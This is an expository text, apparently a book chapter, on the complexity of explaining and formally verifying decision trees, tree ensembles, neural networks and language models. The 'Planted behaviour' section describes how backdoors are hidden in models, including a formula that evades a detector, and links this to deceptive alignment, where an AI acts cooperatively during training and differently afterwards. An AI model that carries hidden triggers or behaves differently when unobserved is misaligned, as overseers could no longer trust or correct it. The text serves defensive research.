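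This means that, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no exact method is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. But the starting network is still designed to be hard. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for networks trained on real data, and that fast methods may exist for networks with few inputs, or with few units whose on-or-off state is uncertain. To find out how hard trained networks usually are to check, researchers run verifiers on them.

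Particular questions can also be easy to answer. Ordyniak and colleagues note that for any model that runs quickly, an auditor can find the smallest change by trying every change of up to k features. With 50 yes-or-no features, that takes 1,275 runs for k = 2 and about 2.4 million for k = 5, which is feasible for a modest network, but about 13 billion for k = 10. They also show that finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete for trees in general, is tractable when only a few of the tree's leaves give one of the two decisions.

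The results also depend on conjectures, including P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. If P = NP, every yes-or-no question in the table would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though the algorithm might be too slow to use.

If the aim is to rank models by interpretability, a stronger objection is that a model can be easy for a person to read but slow for a computer to check, like the dean's network, or the reverse, like a tree with 5,000 leaves. Ordyniak and colleagues give a less contrived example of the first kind, a set of short if-then rules, which looks at least as readable as a tree. Finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed is quick for a tree but coNP-hard for a rule set, because rules can overlap and a program has to work out whether several of them together cover every remaining case.

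### Questions about the model as a whole

Auditors often care more about a lender's general policy than about one refusal. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* examines which features determine the decision for every possible applicant, and the order of difficulty changes again for this question.

For linear models, checking whether a set of features settles one applicant's decision (the local question) takes a single pass over the weights, but checking whether it settles everyone's (the global question) is coNP-complete. Suppose one feature is worth a single point. It affects someone's decision only if the other features can bring the total to exactly one point short of the threshold, and determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total is a classic hard problem when the numbers are large. A scorecard avoids this difficulty because its total can take so few values.

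For both trees and networks, the smallest set of features that is sufficient for every decision (global) is easier to find than the smallest set sufficient for a single decision (local). Going from local to global, the problem drops from NP-complete to P for trees, and from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but the whole model has only one, which contains every feature that ever affects a decision. A program can therefore find the global set by testing features one at a time instead of searching through combinations.

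That set is often too large to be informative, since it must include even a feature that matters to only one applicant in a billion. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version, in which the chosen features only have to settle the decision with some probability, such as 95 percent. For a single decision, the looser version is harder to compute.

Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have missed a payment and have no guarantor. Half of all applicants have missed a payment and half have not, and half of each group have a guarantor. One approved applicant has both a missed payment and a guarantor. Three quarters of all applicants are approved, but only half of those with a missed payment are, so holding that feature of the applicant fixed makes approval less certain. A program that removes features from the fixed set one at a time can therefore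 stop too early, because removing either of two features alone may lower the probability too far even when removing both would not.

Averaging over all applicants gets rid of the problem. Two applicants picked at random get the same decision 62.5 percent of the time. If they have the same payment record, the figure rises to 75 percent. Bassan and colleagues prove that requiring applicants to match on an extra feature never lowers this average. The program can therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the average stays above the target. Once it can't drop any single feature, it can't drop any larger group either. With 30 features, it tries at most 465 removals.

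For a tree, this takes polynomial time if the features are independent. For any other model that runs quickly, including a neural network, it also takes polynomial time if a fixed dataset is used in place of the whole population. The corresponding problem for a single decision is still NP-hard for trees even with independent features, and for networks even with a fixed dataset.

The result for networks is limited because the program runs the network without analysing its weights, so it can't reveal anything about inputs unlike those in the dataset. The definition can also produce trivial answers, because it compares only records that share the chosen values. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, income alone counts as settling every decision in the dataset, regardless of how the network uses it. An auditor would need to group such values into ranges first.

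Another way to concentrate on realistic cases is to train a second model, a detector, to recognise them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for one of the tree's decisions, but it may include pixels that matter only for images that aren't digits, such as pictures of cats. Using a detector to exclude those images gives a better explanation, but the difficulty of finding it then depends on the detector as well as the tree, and the task becomes NP-hard if the detector is a neural network.

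### Planted behaviour

The hardest thing to find in a model may be something that somebody has hidden there. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. An insider might alter a lender's model, for example, so that one odd combination of answers always leads to approval. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of model allow a defender to catch this, and define the task as a game:

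1. An attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered model of the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may disagree with the honest model on no more than a small share of inputs, called ε.
4. The defender receives either the honest model and a random input, or the altered model and the trigger, with equal probability. The defender can read the model in full and has to say which pair it is.

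The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who chose it could make the two pairs look alike, and no defence would work. The defender gets an input to judge because earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor that no fast inspection of the model alone will find.

For small decision trees, the defender only has to count the tests on the input's path. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, no path tests a feature twice, and each yes-or-no feature is equally likely to take either value, independently of the others. A leaf at the end of 17 tests receives one input in 131,072. With at most 1,000 leaves in the tree, those at that depth or deeper together receive less than 1 percent of inputs. So if the defender flags every input whose path has 17 or more tests, false alarms are rare.

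The trigger is also a random input, so in the honest tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf after 16 tests or fewer. In the altered tree, it reaches a leaf with the opposite answer, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the second leaf were also at most 16 tests deep, an input would have to pass at most 32 tests to reach both, and the trees would disagree on at least one input in about 4.3 billion. An attacker who has to change fewer inputs than that must put the trigger at a leaf more than 16 tests deep, where the defender will flag it. The program can count the tests as it runs the tree, so detection takes no longer than a single evaluation.

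The guarantee is limited. Real applicants' features are correlated, so a long path may be ordinary. A backdoor that affects one input in a million could also sit at a shallower leaf and pass the test, and an auditor sampling at random would need about a million tries to find an affected input.

For other kinds of model, a defender can use learning instead. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains several fresh models of the same class on those labels, and takes a vote among them on the suspicious input. A rare quirk is unlikely to appear in the samples, so the fresh models probably won't reproduce it. Given unlimited computing time, this works for any class as long as ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a formal measure of capacity. It is fast for classes that can be learned quickly, including linear models. For general logic circuits, which neural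 networks can imitate, Christiano and colleagues prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no fast detector does appreciably better than guessing. They leave open whether shallow circuits are easier.

They would prefer detectors like the one for trees, which looks at how the model reaches its answer. An obvious counterpart for logical formulas would flag any input that produces an unusual pattern at one of the gates. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this detector. It has a backdoor on a single input, but each gate receives every possible pattern on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual pattern at any gate.

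Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively while it detects signs of training and differently once those signs are gone. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. In deceptive alignment, nobody picks the trigger at random, and the bad behaviour comes from training itself, so a defence that trains fresh models might reproduce it. But a developer's auditor might have the training data and a record of the whole training process, while the defender in the game receives neither.

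## How are random forests and boosted trees checked?

Each tree in a random forest or a set of boosted trees is still a list of boxes, but a hundred trees with 8 leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of leaves. Many of these combinations are impossible because, for example, they require an income both below 30 and above 40. The hard part is working out which ones can occur.

Some properties of tree ensembles are still easy to check. As with a single tree, a feature that no test uses cannot affect the decision. If more income never lowers the output of any single tree, it never lowers the sum, so an auditor can prove monotonicity by comparing leaves one tree at a time. This check is sound but not complete, because an ensemble can be monotonic even when some of its trees are not, if other trees offset their decreases.

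### Small trees can hold a puzzle too

The dean's problem from the previous chapter can be written as an ensemble of tiny trees. Each of the four hundred students has a tree with one test, which adds 1 if the student gets a place. Each forbidden pair has a tree with two tests, which subtracts 1 if both students get places. The total can reach a hundred exactly when an acceptable list of a hundred students exists. A list that includes forbidden pairs may also reach a hundred, but dropping one student from each pair leaves an acceptable list without lowering the total. Each tree is easy to read, but finding out whether the total can reach a hundred means solving the dean's problem.

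Alex Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that checking the robustness of a tree ensemble is NP-complete. They also showed how to write the check as a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for the tests in the trees and constraints that allow one leaf per tree. Solving the program gives an exact answer but can take exponential time.

### Searching for leaves that fit together

Chen and colleagues, whose single-tree algorithm appeared earlier, turned the problem for ensembles into a graph search. Suppose a lender adds up the scores from three trees and approves anyone whose total is above 0. Credit use is the percentage of their credit limit that an applicant has already borrowed.

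| Tree | Leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | credit use at most 30 | −2 |
| 1 | credit use above 30 | +1 |
| 2 | credit use at most 36 | +1 |
| 2 | credit use above 36 | −2 |
| 3 | debt at most 42 | +3 |
| 3 | debt above 42 and up to 60 | +2 |
| 3 | debt above 60 | −6 |

An applicant with credit use of 34 and debt of 40 scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. To check whether a change of up to 5 in each feature could lead to a refusal, the method goes through four steps:

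1. Discard every leaf that the applicant cannot reach. Debt can rise only to 45, so the leaf for debt above 60 goes.
2. Link two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. Here every such pair gets a link except the two leaves that score −2, because credit use cannot be both at most 30 and above 36.
3. Find every set that has one leaf from each tree, with all its leaves linked to each other. Graph theorists call this a clique. There are six.
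4. Add up the scores in each set. The lowest total is 1, so the approval is safe.

Step 3 works because boxes that all overlap in pairs must share at least one point, so each clique corresponds to an applicant who could exist. This isn't true of all shapes; three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. The program repeats the search with different limits to find the smallest change that would flip the decision.

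For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, this takes min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)} time. The first bound is manageable when there are few trees. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves. The second helps when there are few features, even with many trees. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each contain 700 tests, which can divide the space of two features into at most 351 × 351 = 123,201 cells. With twenty features, the same number of tests could produce about 10³¹ cells.

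### Stopping early with a valid bound

Ensembles used in practice often have too many trees and features for the full search, so Chen and colleagues also developed a multi-level version. It begins by ignoring the links and adding up the lowest score the applicant can reach in each tree. In the example, that gives −2 − 2 + 2 = −2. The true total can never be lower than this, so a positive number would have proved the approval safe. A negative number is inconclusive, because the applicant may not be able to reach all of those lowest-scoring leaves at once.

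The program then merges the trees in small groups, keeping only the combinations that overlap. Merging trees 1 and 2 gives combined scores of −1, 2 and −1. The new lower limit is −1 + 2 = 1, which settles the question. In a larger ensemble, each round of merging tightens the limit, and the last round gives the exact answer. Reaching the last round may take exponential time, but an auditor can stop after any round and still have a valid limit.

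The main demonstration in 2019 used a model with 200 boosted trees that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, and was trained to resist small changes to them. For 78 percent of the test images, the method proved that changing the pixels by up to 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not make the model misclassify the digit. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for integer programming.

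Integer programming finds the exact safe distance, while the multi-level method gives a lower limit on it. On that MNIST model, the limit averaged 96 percent of the exact distance. On a spam dataset with ordinary training, it was 66 percent. The largest gain in speed was on a physics dataset, where the time per example fell from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds and the limit was 79 percent of the exact distance.

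### What later verifiers can do

Later tools have made larger exact checks possible. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, translates a voting forest into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. This tool checked 10,500 MNIST images on a task that an earlier verifier could not handle. Gisolfi also used it on medical models and found that adjusting the prediction threshold was enough to make them meet stated safety rules.

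Running times are still hard to predict. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so boosting may not be the reason.

A check over all possible inputs is usually harder than a check around one applicant, because the solver has to search over applicants as well as changes. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for places where a small, steady rise in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. For example, a college might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Deciding whether an ensemble has such a glitch is NP-complete even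 when no tree is more than four tests deep.

Vikriti, an integer-programming tool from Chandra and colleagues, nevertheless found a glitch above a small minimum size in 14 of 15 models, taking at most 438 seconds. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the tool reached its 5,000-second time limit on five models. They say it can handle most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.

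One of the glitches was in a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. More dents in the outlines of the cells usually point to cancer, but over a tiny range the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists agreed that this was an anomaly. But the solver could choose the values of all the other features, so there may be no real patient near the glitch.

A single counterexample is little evidence of how common a fault is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to measure this for protected features such as race or sex. Their tool, XCount, uses the trees' thresholds to divide the input space into cells where the output is constant. It then estimates how many cells have a counterpart that differs only in the protected features but gets a very different output. The settings used in the tests guaranteed an estimate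 within 10 percent of the true count with at least 90 percent confidence.

Given 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, while the next best tool solved 721. XCount failed to solve about half the problems even though the ensembles were modest in size, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space. A regulator should be careful with such a rule because XCount gives every cell equal weight, and 1 percent of the cells could contain no applicants or most of them.

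### Training ensembles that are easy to check

A developer can also make verification easier in advance by spacing out the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature. In the lender's ensemble, trees 1 and 2 test credit use at 30 and 36. A change of up to 5 could move the applicant at 34 across either threshold, but not both, and such conflicts make verification hard. If the thresholds were more than 10 apart, no applicant could be within 5 of both.

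*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart, where k is the maximum change to the input. Changes that flip different trees then never conflict, so the auditor can run the single-tree algorithm on each tree and combine the results. With 101 voting trees, a correct decision is safe if no more than 50 of them can be made to vote the wrong way.

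If the limit applies to the total change across all features, the program sorts the trees by how much change each one needs and combines the 51 smallest amounts. This takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total. A forest of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, so the check is very fast.

Ordinary training almost never produces such a forest, because the trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most important features. The training program therefore grows more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and moves thresholds apart to meet the condition. This can fail or make the model less accurate. The table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest change tested on each dataset. Robustness here means the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

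| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST (T-shirt or dress) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam (spam) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The table gives a range where SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests, ran out of time on some inputs. In a separate comparison on MNIST, SILVA took 14,448 seconds and failed on 190 images, while the large-spread verifier took 129 seconds and had no failures. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, which seems generous for the malware data, where the error rate rises from 2 to 12 percent. With 25 shallower trees, the loss was at most 0.02, but those forests were often less accurate to begin with.

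Large-spread training reduces accuracy less for boosted trees. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, changed the LightGBM training program so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. When the limit applied to each feature separately, the large-spread models were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three datasets tested. The check takes O(N) time because it only adds up the worst reachable score in each tree. The multi-level method starts with the same sum, but for a large-spread ensemble the sum is exact.

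If the limit applies to the total change or to the number of features changed, the problem is still NP-hard. An attacker must then divide a limited amount of change among the trees, and the same amount shifts the score more in some trees than in others. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which you choose the most valuable set of items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. Programs can often solve it quickly, and the verifier took no more than 8 seconds for 500 test cases under these limits. The large-spread models lost at most 0.03 in accuracy.

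The fast check covers only changes up to k, which a developer has to choose before training. It also checks only robustness around given inputs, so it would not find a glitch elsewhere.

### A few large trees or many small ones

Explaining an ensemble's decisions is also much harder than explaining a single tree's. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) covers the four questions from the previous chapter: finding the smallest change, finding the smallest sufficient reason, checking a proposed reason and counting completions. In general, all four are in the same complexity classes for tree ensembles as for ReLU networks. They remain hard even when every tree has a fixed maximum size.

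Having fewer trees helps. For a fixed number of trees, k, with at most m leaves each, a program can answer three of the four questions in polynomial time by going through roughly mᵏ combinations of leaves. It can also compute Shapley values, a common way of dividing the credit for a decision among the features, in polynomial time if the features are independent. The fourth question, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for one tree, but a program can still find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed.

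An ensemble of two trees with 400 leaves each has 160,000 combinations of leaves, while an ensemble of a hundred trees with 8 leaves each has about 10⁹⁰, as mentioned earlier, even though both have 800 leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, although a person might well find the shallow trees easier to read.

For linear models, by contrast, checking a sufficient reason or finding the smallest change is easy for one model but intractable in general for an ensemble of two. Suppose one model approves applicants with a total of at least 1,000, the other approves those with a total of at most 1,000, and the lender requires both approvals. Someone gets a loan only if their total is exactly 1,000, so an auditor again has to find a way to hit an exact total, which is hard unless the weights are small whole numbers,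 as on a scorecard.

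## How far does formal verification of neural networks reach?

Verifiers for neural networks work much like the multi-level method for tree ensembles. They compute a limit that the output cannot cross, and if that limit is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases. Researchers have proved properties of networks with thousands and sometimes millions of weights this way. For large language models, they have achieved a weaker result, bounding the probability of a bad reply to one prompt at a time.

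### Limits on the output

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. One of the two units is always zero, so y is just x without its sign and never exceeds 1. Suppose an auditor wants a program to prove this.

Interval arithmetic bounds each unit's output between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is too loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1 and the second only when x is −1.

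Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit's input is never positive, so it outputs 0 and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the bound is proved. This method is called branch and bound, and this example needs only one split.

Most leading verifiers start from a tighter method called linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit by linear functions of x rather than by constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum, so no split is necessary.

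Bounding each unit with straight lines does not always prove the tightest limit. On the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5. To prove an upper limit, the program needs a line above the first unit and a line below the second. Even with the best slope for the lower line, it can only prove a limit of 0.75. If it splits the range at x = 0 and bounds each part separately, the same method proves 0.5.

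### How the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if its input could be either negative or positive. Splitting on it creates one case in which the unit is off and another in which it is on. Each case may contain more undecided units, so the number of cases can double with each additional unit. Ten undecided units can lead to 1,024 cases, and thirty to more than a billion. No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because a network can encode a hard logic puzzle.

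Once every unit is decided, the network is linear and a program can compute the limit exactly, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. It usually stops long before it has split every unit, because a split also tightens the bounds on other units. In the first example, one split decided both units, so the proof needed two cases instead of four.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small problems and splits on units for larger ones. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, the number of boxes would be 925 digits long.

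### The yearly competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools that competed on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 optional ones. Each check consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and teams must choose their settings before they see the final checks.

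A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100 points, and the others receive proportionally fewer.

The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. It combines linear bound propagation, whose slopes it tunes automatically, with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 checks on the regular benchmarks, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second and settled 2,437 checks.

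The July 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 checks on 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 checks, or 94 percent. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

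The SuperSimple entry shows how much of this depends on splitting. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without branch and bound. Running without a graphics processor, it found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs.

The table gives the winner's results on five of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Checks | Average time limit | Settled |
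|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes | 95% |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 30 seconds | 84% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |

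People choose benchmarks to be challenging, so these percentages are not success rates for typical inputs. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that basic bound propagation can settle. On another set of 60 image checks, selected to include very hard cases, α,β-CROWN settled 63 percent. Before that selection, it had run on 60,000 checks of the same six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and timed out on 5 percent.

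### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

The collision-avoidance networks, which advise aircraft on which way to turn, have 300 units and five inputs describing the aircraft's state. When researchers first checked the ten standard properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

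The image generators in the table have up to 5,000 times as many weights as those networks but only five inputs, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 checks. It did worse on the simple image classifiers, which are much smaller than the largest generators but have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the time limit was 30 seconds for each classifier check and about 17 minutes for each generator check.

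The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on the property being checked. VGG-16, an image network with 138 million weights, takes in 150,528 numbers per image. Its benchmark has 18 checks, some of which allow only one pixel to change while others allow every pixel to change. When only one pixel can change, most of the input is fixed and far fewer units are undecided, so the same network can be much easier to check. Similarly, the robustness checks on aircraft parts allow only 2 to 16 of the 400 or more inputs to change.

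Architecture can make even a tiny network hard to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16. They are deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and as a result they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

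The main obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The model gives each part a score s, computes eˢ, and divides by the total over all parts to get weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the information from the parts. Changing any score changes every weight, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a loose result.

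*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of a softmax-weighted average when each score has its own range. The method sorts the values being averaged, gives the m smallest their highest allowed scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every m. For 16 values, it checks 17 candidates instead of all 65,536 combinations of highest and lowest scores.

They tested the method on small attention models, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03. For a model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust rose from 20 to 78 percent. For a model that recognises all ten digits, it rose from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The method is exact only when the scores vary independently. In a real model they all depend on the same image, which leaves much of the looseness in the bounds.

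### What the proofs cover

Most checks on image networks concern robustness around one image. In the vision transformer benchmark, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may move by up to one step in either direction. Even if the values could only move in whole steps, the number of altered images would have 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of them, which is more than any amount of testing could cover.

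But these proofs cover only images that a person could not tell apart. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change its colour values far more than the proof covers, and another photograph of the same object needs its own proof. In a benchmark for indoor robots, some checks cover a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Researchers summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can also prove robustness. One of the networks behind the hard set of 60 classifies 83.5 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of object. Its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2 steps. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57.2 percent correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. Ordinary training reaches well over 90 percent on this test,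 so training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy considerably.

Verifiers can check broader properties when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance checks cover whole ranges of flight conditions. Another benchmark tests whether safety conditions hold in every state a simple control system could be in, within fixed bounds. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve checks, finding counterexamples in six.

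Even a proof that covers every flight condition applies only to the network's advice. It assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the pilot or autopilot responds as expected. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes a separate competition that addresses part of this gap by verifying networks together with the physical systems they control.

The gap is wider for text. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks a small network that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark defines a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the same question. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as that question. It cannot prove that a new rewording will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model, which nobody has verified.

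### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late programming error. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

The competition's organisers usually find out that a claimed proof is wrong when another tool produces a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the mistake goes unnoticed. Two benchmarks are meant to catch these mistakes. One contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and the other contains networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger safeguard would be for verifiers to write each proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

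Rounding is a subtler problem. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but hardware stores numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips may add long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs.

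In 2025, the contest's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance admitted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the claimed proofs. Wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 for NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound.

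The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claimed to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases still depend on the machine and software used.

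Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi likewise prove their method sound for exact arithmetic but run most of their experiments in ordinary floating point. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a standard processor. An auditor using another tool could ask for a proof with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error and check the same property with a second, independent verifier.

### Probability bounds for language models

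Proving that a language model never gives a bad answer to any prompt is a much larger task. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a sound verifier with only black-box access would, in the worst case, have to try essentially all of them.

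One proposal is to translate the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a number attached to each transition, for which good checking methods exist. So far, the proposal covers a transformer with one layer. The procedure also requires a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would cover every pairing of about 2.5 billion beginnings with as many endings.

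Other researchers fix a single prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a bad reply. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so its possible replies form a tree. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that explores this tree from the most probable branches down. Suppose the property is that a reply contains no private email address. After a few steps, the tool might have found complete replies that satisfy the property with a total probability of 0.50, and complete replies that violate it with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.35 belongs to replies it has not finished exploring. The true probability that a reply satisfies the property must therefore lie between 0.50, if none of those replies satisfy it, and 0.85, if all of them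 do.

These limits are certain at every step, so the auditor can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a good reply is below 0.9. In the example, the program could already certify the prompt as risky, even with a third of the probability unexplored.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, most of them built to provoke bad behaviour, and replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks. They ran 32 prompts at once and finished each task in under 25 minutes, using one high-end graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

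| Model | Task | Risky | Safe | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Toxic text | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. The comparison overstates BEAVER's lead over sampling, because this method adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it has seen and ignores how often bad ones occur. For Llama-3.3-70B, toxic replies had an average probability of at least 76 percent. An auditor who drew 20 random replies to a typical prompt would almost certainly see enough toxic ones to be confident that the rate was far above 10 percent. This would take at most 640 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average of 511. BEAVER's advantage is that its answer is certain and the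 same every time.

A "safe" verdict still allows a bad reply up to 10 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million would be very difficult, because the unexplored replies often had a combined probability of 20 percent or more.

BEAVER can also check whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its written reasoning, which people sometimes read to judge whether the model is safe. In the coding task, Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure in 22 percent of those cases for one model and 49 percent for another.

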